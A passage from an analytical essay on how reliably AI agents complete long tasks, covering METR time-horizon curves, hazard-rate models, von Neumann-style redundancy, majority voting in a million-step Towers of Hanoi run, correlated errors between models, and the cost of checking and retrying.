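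Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) treated the human times as uncertain and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but increases steadily outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

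Agents' time horizons appear to be far shorter on everyday work than METR's chart suggests. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, agents manage tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may arise because an employee who knows the code can finish a job much faster than the newcomers METR timed, but Naam puts that effect at tenfold at most.

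METR's tasks also differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats a list of differences that METR's own researchers drew up, including that very few of the tasks are "punishing". If real work is more punishing, more mistakes will be fatal, and success will fall faster with length than it does in METR's data.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes. Between the two models, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled.

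The steepness b of METR's fitted curve is about 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the newer model's success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. It fails more often on fairly short tasks, and succeeds more often on very long ones, than a model with a steeper curve and the same 50% horizon would. This flattening does not seem to be a general trend. In the original data, which run to early 2025, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days respectively.

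For most jobs, an 80% success rate is still a low standard. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and the result would be sensitive to faults in the suite. Three broken tasks among 228 would keep the measured success rate below 99%. Any estimate of the 99% horizon therefore has to assume a shape for the curve relating success rate to task length.

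### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest shape available. He borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying in the next minute. The success rate is then

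success rate = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

and the 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the formula pⁿ with human minutes in place of steps.

To find the horizon for any other success rate s, set the formula equal to s and solve for t:

t = T₅₀ × ln s / ln 0.5.

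The 80% horizon is then 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times, or about one seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If they double every four months, the gap would be about two years.

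For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 15. Ord judged by eye that the exponential fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, and it needs one parameter instead of two. The rule fits the later Claude Opus 4.5 much worse, predicting an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 27.

Ord tentatively concluded that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes", because a constant hazard would arise if a task were a long series of subtasks and failing any one of them failed the whole task. But exponential decay in the success rate is not evidence of poor recovery, since the success rate of an agent that repairs 99% of its errors also decays exponentially.

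People did not fit the pattern. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Under a constant hazard they should have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. Another possible explanation he gave is that METR's human curve pools people of different ability. The weaker ones fail early and the stronger ones dominate the results on long tasks, so the group's hazard falls even if each individual's stays constant.

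### Hamilton's falling hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, the usual next choice in survival analysis when a constant hazard is too simple:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

The scale λ stretches the whole curve along the time axis. The shape κ (kappa) determines how the hazard changes. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. The hazard rises if κ is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1, so whatever survives the early period becomes less and less likely to fail. With a κ of 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the task length doubles.

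Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. Leading models clustered between 0.6 and 0.9, while humans had a κ of about 0.37, so the human hazard falls faster with length. Larger and more capable models had lower hazards overall, but he found no correlation between model size and κ. When METR released new data in February, Hamilton repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 4.5 included. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 now had about the same λ as humans, but humans still had the lower κ. He read this as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work, though less well than people do, and warned that he was estimating two correlated quantities from limited data.

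This result persuaded Ord, who acknowledged in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* on 4 February 2026 that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have settled the matter, since a Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and therefore always fits at least as well.

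Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a κ closer to the human value because the gap between its two horizons was large. A Weibull curve through those two points would need a κ of about 0.48, but the estimate from the full data was similar to those for other agents. He tentatively attributed the difference to noise in the data for individual models.

METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace is consistent with progress having come through λ. Ord points out in the web version of his 2025 essay that this holds whatever the shape of the curve. All horizons grow by the same factor only if the whole curve stretches, which means the hazard has fallen by that factor throughout.

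### How uncertain the 99% horizon is

For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, the two survival curves imply very different lengths at other success rates:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 hours | 37 hours |
| 50% | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% | 97 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 90% | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |

For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard gives a higher success rate than a constant one on tasks longer than that horizon and a lower success rate on shorter tasks. Hamilton's curve therefore gives a far shorter horizon at 99% reliability than Ord's does.

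METR's logistic curve also has two parameters and fits the data about as well as the Weibull. Of 14 language models, 7 were fitted better by the Weibull and 7 by the logistic, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. Yet Ord reports that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic. He leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he considers horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain".

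The size of the disagreement is unclear. Hamilton gives ratios of 10 and 100, both for 99.9% reliability, so at least one of the labels must be wrong. He also writes that the two curves are basically equal between 20% and 80% success. If a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 and a logistic curve agree exactly at 20% and 80%, their horizons differ about fourfold at 99%, twelvefold at 99.9% and 35-fold at 99.99%. With a higher κ they differ less. A twentyfold gap at 99% would therefore require the fitted curves to diverge well below 99% success. A smaller gap is more likely if they agree as closely as Hamilton describes.

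Even the fourfold gap is awkward, because it separates an agent that can be trusted with a minute of human work from one that can be trusted with only 15 seconds.

The Weibull curve is also doubtful at very high reliability. With a κ of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, it gives people a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second. No task is that short, so the curve cannot literally describe how reliable people are at easy work, and its 99% horizon for agents deserves similar caution. Hamilton suggests collecting data on large numbers of easy tasks, and estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to tell the two curves apart at very high reliability.

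### What a falling hazard shows

Survival analysis usually follows the same patients or machines through time, but METR's data record only whether each run ended in success or failure. The hazard "in the second hour" therefore comes from comparing success rates on one set of tasks that take people an hour and a different set that take two hours.

This matters if some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, and that its hazard on any given task never changes. Its success rates would be:

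| Task length | Hard tasks (half-life 1 hour) | Easy tasks (half-life 16 hours) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 16 hours | practically 0 | 50% | 25% |

Over all tasks, 73% of runs survive the first hour, and 80% of those survive the second (58% of all runs). The hazard is constant on every task, but it appears to fall overall because most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks. A Weibull curve through the values at 1 and 16 hours has a κ of about 0.53. A mix of just two kinds of task can therefore produce a steeper decline in hazard than Hamilton found for leading models, even if no agent ever recovers from an error. Ord described this effect in a footnote in 2025, and it applies to Hamilton's result as well.

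METR's tasks vary in how reliably an agent completes them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each run of every task, six runs would all have succeeded on only one task in 64. GPT-5's 50% horizon, then about 2 hours 17 minutes, is largely the length at which it can do half the tasks and can't do the other half, so it is a poor guide to the odds on any particular task.

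OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per hour of task length, doubling the length would have squared the success rate, to about 21%. But success also depended heavily on the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A larger share of easier work among the longer tasks could by itself explain why their success rate fell less than a constant hazard predicts.

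Human time may also be an uneven measure of how many chances an agent has to go wrong. A task that takes a person twice as long might contain only one and a half times as many difficult steps, because longer projects involve more routine work. If the agent has the same risk of a fatal error at every difficult step, its success rate plotted against human time would then follow a Weibull curve with a κ of about 0.6. A risk that comes once per task, such as misreading the instructions, would have a similar effect, because it weighs most heavily on short tasks. Fithian's nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is direct evidence that difficulty for AI does not rise steadily with human time.

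The contrast with people is also hard to interpret. The human κ of 0.37 could mean that people repair more of their mistakes than agents do, as Hamilton and Ord both suspect. But the human data mix different people as well as different tasks, while each model has its own curve. This extra mixing would lower the human κ even if people and agents recovered equally well.

From the GPT-4 of March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon measured by METR grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes. If the whole curve stretched by the same factor, failures that agents did not repair became about 90 times rarer per minute of human work. This counts against any argument for a limit that assumes the rate of fatal errors is fixed from one model to the next. The data do not show how much of the gain came from making fewer mistakes and how much from repairing more of them. The abstract of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete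 Long Software Tasks* attributes longer horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

The fitted curves cannot separate these causes, because they use only the outcome of each run. To measure repair, researchers would need to record when each error occurs and whether the agent later fixes it, or plant the same error at different points in many runs of one task and count the recoveries. Repeating a single task many times would also remove the mixture of easy and hard tasks. If the hazard still fell during those runs, that would be much better evidence that agents correct themselves.

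## Voting and redundancy: what they achieve and where they stop

Voting can make a scaffolded agent more reliable than the model inside it, as long as the model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. Designers of early computers faced a similar problem with unreliable vacuum tubes. The theory of such redundancy goes back to *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, five lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in January 1952 and published in 1956.

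### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann imagined a machine made of simple parts, which he called organs. Each organ outputs yes or no, with a fixed probability ε of being wrong each time it operates. It seems that such a machine can't be more reliable than a single organ, because its answer comes from a final organ that errs as often as the others.

His first remedy was to build three copies of the machine and feed their outputs into an organ that reports the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The majority organ can also fail, so the final output is wrong with probability

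η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the machine repeats this procedure stage after stage and ε is below 1/6, the error rate settles not far above ε. For example, organs that fail 8% of the time can keep a machine at about 10% errors however many stages it has. If ε is above 1/6, the error rate rises to 50%, so the output is no better than random.

The figure of 1/6 applies to the most favourable arrangement of organs. For arbitrary machines, von Neumann's proof required ε, the probability that an organ fails, to be below 0.73%, and the number of organs roughly tripled with each further stage of the calculation. A calculation of 160 stages needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ organs, which he estimated to be somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

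A second design, called multiplexing, avoids this explosion. It replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires. The bundle means yes if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal, and no if at most 7% do. After each operation, extra organs push that share back towards 100% or 0%, so small errors do not build up. This works for ε below 1.07%. Von Neumann calculated that with ε at 0.5%, an operation would fail with a probability of 2.7% if each bundle had 1,000 wires, and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ if it had 10,000. With 20,000 wires, the probability was more than 500 million times smaller than with 10,000.

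Failures become exponentially rarer as the bundles grow, so the bundle size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Later work on noisy circuits relies on the same relation. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) states more generally that wherever reliable computation is possible, repeating it n times and taking the majority reduces the error exponentially in n. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes the extra gates that von Neumann's circuits need below the threshold as a "modest overhead".

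The overhead can be large even though it grows slowly. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run eight hours, or about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, between errors. He called the technique impractical for the components of his day. The bundles have to be this large partly because the error rate he assumed, 0.5%, is within a factor of about two of the threshold.

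Gács (1986) points out that in a computer made of unreliable parts, information decays wherever it is stored, and the machine must actively maintain it. A scaffold avoids this problem because it keeps its results on an ordinary disk and counts votes with ordinary code, both of which are practically free of error. Only the model calls are unreliable. Setting ε to zero in the formula for the majority organ leaves 3η² − 2η³, which shrinks towards zero with repeated voting if η starts below one half. The threshold for the model's error rate is therefore 50%, and no unreliable final component limits how low the error can go. Three rounds of majorities of three, or 27 calls, would cut an error rate of 20% to about 0.3%, if the errors are independent.

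### The first answer to lead by k votes

Meyerson and colleagues used a rule that needs fewer model calls in their million-step experiment. For each step, the scaffold keeps sampling answers until one leads every other by k votes. An easy step ends after k calls, and a step takes more only when the sampled answers disagree.

To see how reliable this is, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and otherwise goes to one particular wrong answer. This is the worst case for a given p, because scattered wrong answers do not accumulate votes as fast. Take any run of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap all the right votes with the wrong ones. The result is a run in which the wrong answer wins. The two runs differ only in the k surplus votes, so the first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, however long they are. Every winning run has exactly one such mirror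 image, and therefore the right answer wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If the model is right 99% of the time, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1 with a single vote, 9,801 to 1 with a lead of two votes, about 970,000 to 1 with a lead of three, and about 96 million to 1 with a lead of four.

A task of s steps in which every error is fatal succeeds with probability Pˢ. For this to reach a target t, the lead must satisfy, to a very close approximation,

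k ≥ ln(s / −ln t) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

For a million steps and a 90% chance of overall success, the numerator is about 16.1. With p = 0.99, the denominator is 4.6, and the result, 3.5, rounds up to a lead of 4. With p = 0.6, the denominator is only 0.41, so the lead must be 40.

Each vote adds an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, to the right answer's lead, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls to reach a lead of k. The table gives the results for a 90% chance of finishing the whole task.

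| Accuracy of one vote (p) | Lead k, a million steps | Calls per step | Lead k, a billion steps | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 200 | 57 | 285 |
| 0.51 | 402 | 20,100 | 575 | 28,750 |

At p = 0.5, the two answers are equally likely to win whatever k is, so no number of votes is enough. Below 0.5, voting makes the result worse. With a single rival answer and a required lead of ten votes, a model that is right 40% of the time would pick the right answer less than 2% of the time. When the wrong answers are scattered, voting can work with p below 0.5, as long as no wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

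If one call costs c, the whole task costs about c × s × k/(2p − 1). The lead k grows with the logarithm of s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s. The steps must run in order, but the votes for each step can run at the same time, so the elapsed time grows only in proportion to s.

This result bears on premise 5, the claim that the resources needed for error correction outgrow those available. At 99% accuracy per vote, making a task a thousand times longer raises the error-correction overhead from 4.1 to 5.1. Under these assumptions, the version of the premise in which the resources needed grow exponentially with task length is false. Accuracy affects the overhead far more than length does, since a fall in accuracy per vote from 99% to 60% multiplies the overhead by about 49.

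But the derivation relies on strong assumptions: every step is equally hard, every vote is independent of the others, the task has already been divided into steps, and a program can tell whether two answers are the same.

### Towers of Hanoi as a test

The puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues chose, Towers of Hanoi, meets most of these conditions. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

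Towers of Hanoi was already at the centre of a dispute. In 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which gave puzzles of increasing size to models that reason before answering. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the models usually solved Towers of Hanoi with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate plummeted to zero. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from Cognizant, the company behind the million-step experiment, puts the collapse at about eight disks and adds that the models failed even when they had enough tokens left to finish.

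Compounding errors could produce a sudden collapse of this kind even if the model doesn't stop being able to reason at some level of difficulty. Suppose it makes each move correctly 99% of the time and cannot undo a mistake. It would then solve five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, six disks 53%, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and nine disks less than 1%. Plotted against the number of disks, the success rate falls sharply because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. This calculation can't show that compounding errors caused the collapse in the models Apple tested.

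At least three replies to the Apple paper appeared by July 2025. One, by Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, recasts the "reasoning cliff" as an "agentic gap" in its title. Meyerson and colleagues leave aside what the collapse shows about whether models really think, but they answer the objection that a model could write a short program to solve the puzzle. They agree that it could, but they excluded models with access to tools because they wanted to test whether a system can carry out a very large number of decisions made by models.

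### A million moves without a mistake

With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the previous move, the current position of the disks and a fixed strategy, and had to return the next move and the resulting positions. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the strategy is to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it is to make the only legal move that leaves that disk in place. Because the strategy is supplied, the experiment tests execution, not planning.

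Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on random samples of moves. Each model's error rate stayed about constant as the number of disks increased, which the formula requires to apply to larger puzzles. They then used the formula to compare total costs. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest mistakes, but gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length first, had by far the lowest projected cost among the commercial models. By their calculation, a more expensive reasoning model would cost more in total than gpt-4.1-mini even if it never made a mistake and needed only one call per move.

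The target was a 95% chance of success, which required a lead of three votes. The scaffold discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, and asked the model again. With these rules, it completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The run needed more than three million calls. The shortest response in the first round of voting was 256 tokens, so unless later responses were shorter, the run generated over 800 million output tokens. Meyerson and colleagues say that choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. Nearly all the expense came from the first three rounds of voting, because the number of undecided moves then fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. Error correction therefore added an overhead of only slightly more than a factor of three.

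A simpler rule, in which the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle with the same responses. This suggests that the result did not depend on the exact voting procedure. There was only one run, but it contained more than a million opportunities for a fatal error.

### Several steps in one call

Meyerson and colleagues assigned one move to each model call. They argue that assigning more moves per call would make the cost rise steeply. Cognizant repeats this claim without stating the conditions it depends on.

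Suppose each call handles m moves and the scaffold compares whole sequences. A sequence is entirely right with probability pᵐ. The model of voting in Meyerson and colleagues lets it compete with one other sequence, which contains a single mistake and has probability pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p). Together these two account for a share pᵐ⁻¹ of all responses. Everything else matches neither competitor and is wasted, so the cost of a usable vote is multiplied by 1/pᵐ⁻¹:

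| Moves per call (m) | Cost multiplier at p = 0.99 | Cost multiplier at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10⁴³ | 22,000 |

The cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps per call, but this matters only once a call contains more steps than the model usually completes without a mistake. For a model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves, putting ten moves in each call would raise the cost of a vote by 1%. It might even save money overall, since the scaffold would send the rules and the strategy a tenth as often.

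GPT-5's result in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues allows a rough comparison. It completed 2,176 additions in one response at least 80% of the time. A million such steps would need about 460 responses in sequence. If the scaffold voted only on the total at the end of each one, a lead of seven would give a better than 90% chance of overall success, at about 12 calls per block and 5,400 calls altogether. The overhead of 12 is higher than with single moves and an accurate model, but it is no explosion. (This calculation again assumes independent errors.)

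Much of the waste in the last two rows of the table comes from the rule that whole sequences must match. A scaffold could instead compare the sequences move by move, keep the opening on which they all agree, and start again from there. With 99% accuracy, four sequences of 1,000 moves would on average agree on about the first 24. The model would then generate around 160 moves for every one the scaffold keeps, compared with about 47,000 under exact matching of whole sequences. The number of moves generated per move kept would grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, not exponentially.

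The formula also assumes that a model never corrects a mistake within the same response. A model that can recover while it reasons has a much better chance than pᵐ of reaching the right result. The formula can also overstate the chance of success, because it holds p constant as m grows, while Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy falls over a long history. Short steps remain a sensible choice for a small, cheap model, but the exponential cost comes from one way of voting and does not show that long calls are unworkable.

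### Errors that votes cannot remove

Voting depends most on the assumption that repeated votes on the same step are independent. Suppose two models are both right on 99.9% of single attempts. The first has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error on every step, while the second always gets 999 steps out of a thousand right and always gets the other one wrong. A test with one attempt per question can't distinguish them. Voting removes almost all of the first model's errors, but it can't correct the second's because that model never produces the right answer on the step it fails.

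More generally, let q be the share of steps on which the model's most common answer is wrong. On those steps extra votes only make the wrong answer more certain to win, so the chance of completing s steps cannot exceed

(1 − q)ˢ,

however many votes the scaffold takes. If q is one in 10,000, a task of 10,000 steps succeeds at most 37% of the time. To complete a million steps with a 90% chance, the model's most common answer can be wrong on no more than about one step in 9.5 million. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes the same effect as a hidden bias that is sometimes active and then pushes many agents to one wrong answer, and names the result "confabulation consensus".

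Voting is also unreliable, though less so, on steps where the right answer is only slightly more likely than a wrong one. Requiring a lead of three votes is ample when the model is right 99.9% of the time, but if it is right 60% of the time and there is one rival answer, the wrong answer wins the vote 23% of the time. A few such steps can ruin a long task while barely changing the average error rate that the designer used to choose the required lead, k.

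One way Meyerson and colleagues looked for correlated errors was to run gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves before the main experiment. No move was wrong in both runs. If the model's errors had all been of the fixed kind, at a rate of one in a thousand, about ten moves would have failed twice. But 10,000 moves is a small sample next to the million in the full puzzle. If three moves in 10,000 had been wrong every time, the full puzzle would have been hopeless, yet there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none of them in the sample. The flawless run of the full puzzle is better evidence, because by the same reasoning it makes a q above roughly three in a million unlikely for this model on this puzzle.

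The full run also showed that the errors were not completely independent. If they were, then at an error rate of one in a thousand, the first two votes would both be wrong on about one of the million moves. The count was much higher when the scaffold accepted long answers, and higher still when a program tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them.

In one of the long responses, the model listed a disk as movable although the smallest disk lay on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves instead of the single one the strategy guarantees, wrote "Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think", and repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average much, so discarding them helped mainly by removing some of the errors that recur on the same move.

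The strictest test came at step 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other step. The position was ordinary, and the right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some responses mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one and moved disk 13 onto that peg instead. These responses disagreed about where in the stack disk 13 ended up. Because the scaffold counted answers as the same only if both the move and the resulting position matched, the votes for this wrong move were split between two candidates. The split helped the right answer, even though exact matching is very wasteful for long sequences.

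Meyerson and colleagues do not explain why this move was harder than the rest, and call such anomalies an open problem in machine learning. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes or adding noise to it, so that one unlucky phrasing does not affect every sample. Von Neumann had to deal with correlation too. In his bundles, wires that had just split from a common source always carried the same signal, so a majority vote among them corrected nothing. He had the machine shuffle the wires before each vote. Shuffling works because the errors are on particular wires, but rewording a prompt may not remove a misunderstanding that is in the model itself.

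### Do different models make different mistakes?

Another remedy is to have several models vote, in the hope that companies using different data and designs produce models with different weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

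Researchers counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. In the larger of two collections of models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected if the models chose among the wrong options at random. In the smaller collection, it was 60%, compared with 33%. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more than others. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of their shared errors, although no public information links the two.

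The finding about accurate models is the most worrying for voting, because a designer would naturally pick the best models. The size of the effect is less certain. Some questions have misleading options that would also attract people, so random choice is a low baseline for them. When the official answer is wrong, two good models will agree on the correct answer and the test will record a shared error. The figures also describe what happens when both models fail, not how often they both fail, so they do not give a value for q.

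*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) measured how often models fail together. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama had to decide which outcome had occurred in prediction markets, and each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases. The two therefore fail together on roughly 14% of questions, and the majority cannot be right on those. This limits voting to about 86% accuracy, less than half the improvement that independent errors would allow.

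Forecasting errors seem to be even more strongly correlated. On 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini (1 would be a perfect correlation). For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison probably overstates how alike the models are. Part of the correlation comes from the events themselves, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The human figures also come from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions.

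Letting the models discuss their answers does not reliably solve the problem, because discussion makes their votes less independent. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a test of systems in which several agents debate a question, includes a manual review of 100 failures. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, an agent had given the right answer, but the procedure for choosing a final answer missed it. The review covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often debate corrects a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which applies the mathematics of error-correcting codes to groups of agents, leaves debate outside its main theory because the agents' messages can be both persuasive and wrong.

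Adding still more models reduces the error rate only up to a point. *DIANOIA* (2026) gives a formula for a group of reviewers who each err with probability ε₀ and whose errors have a correlation of ρ. As the group grows, its chance of error falls towards ε₀ × ρ but not below it. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.3, that limit is 3%.

These measurements all come from questions that models often get wrong, and q should be much smaller for simple steps, as it was for moves in Towers of Hanoi. The size of q on the steps of real projects matters more than the price of extra votes. On any step where the model's most common answer is wrong, the scaffold needs a checker that can recognise the mistake however often the model repeats it.

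## Checking and retrying: how much depends on detecting errors

A checker judges each answer separately, so checking can work on steps where voting fails. If a model gets a step right once in a hundred attempts, a scaffold with a perfect checker can keep calling the model until an answer passes, which takes about a hundred attempts. The number of calls needed for a whole task then depends on how soon the checker catches a failure and how often it passes wrong work.

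### Retrying with and without checkpoints

An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task and one chance in 1,024 of completing a ten-hour task. If a failure shows only at the end, the agent needs an average of 1,024 ten-hour attempts, or 10,240 agent-hours. If a perfect check follows every hour of work, and the agent saves its progress each time it passes, each hour-long stage takes two attempts on average, and the whole task takes about 20 agent-hours.

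More generally, for a half-life of h hours and a check every d hours, a stage succeeds with probability 2^(−d/h), so the error-correction overhead is

2^(d/h).

The length of the task does not appear in this formula. It matters only if the first check comes at the end, because d is then the length of the whole task. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, the average costs in agent-hours are:

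| Time between checks | 10-hour task | 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12 | 24 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 40 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 80 |
| 5 hours | 320 | 640 |
| One check at the end | 10,240 | about 21 million |

With regular checks, the work needed is proportional to the task's length, so doubling the length doubles the work. With only one check at the end, doubling the length multiplies the work by 2,048.

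Detecting errors is not enough, because the agent must also be able to return to its last good state. An agent that notices every failure within the hour but must then start again from the beginning needs ten successful hours in a row, which takes 2,046 hours on average. That is a fifth of the time needed without checks, but it still roughly doubles with each hour added to the task. An agent can easily restore files under version control, but it can't recover a backup it has deleted or take back an email it has sent.

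The calculation also assumes that checks take no time. If each one takes c hours, the overhead becomes (1 + c/d) × 2^(d/h), and very frequent checks take more time than they save. With a six-minute check, the overhead is lowest at an interval of about 20 minutes, where it is 1.6. With a one-hour check, the best interval is about 48 minutes and the overhead is 3.9. Neither the best interval nor the overhead depends on the length of the task.

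This changes if every check has to cover all the work done so far, as when a reviewer must reread a whole report after each new chapter. If the agent checks every hour, and each check takes six minutes per hour of work completed so far, the overhead is about 12 for a 100-hour task and about 100 for a 1,000-hour task. The total time grows roughly with the square of the task's length, which is fast but far slower than exponential growth.

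Under the remaining assumption, a constant hazard, every retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. But if the agent has misunderstood a stage and fails it every time, a perfect check will reject every retry.

### Repeated sampling

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how much retries alone improve a model's results. They sampled many solutions to each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of faults reported in real software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. The best system limited to one attempt solved 43%.

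If the model had had a 15.9% chance on every fault, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. They left 44% unsolved, so its chance of success must have varied enormously from one fault to another. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, and that an exponentiated power law can describe it:

coverage = exp(−a × k^(−b)),

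where k is the number of samples and a and b are positive constants. A curve of this kind through the two SWE-bench Lite results would reach 80% at about 24,000 samples and 90% at about 870,000. Those numbers lie far outside the data, but they show how quickly retries become expensive when the unsolved problems are the ones on which the model is hardly ever right.

The 56% also depends on the benchmark's own tests, which determined whether any of the 250 samples counted as correct. An engineer fixing a new bug has no such tests and would have to write some or find another way to choose among 250 proposed fixes.

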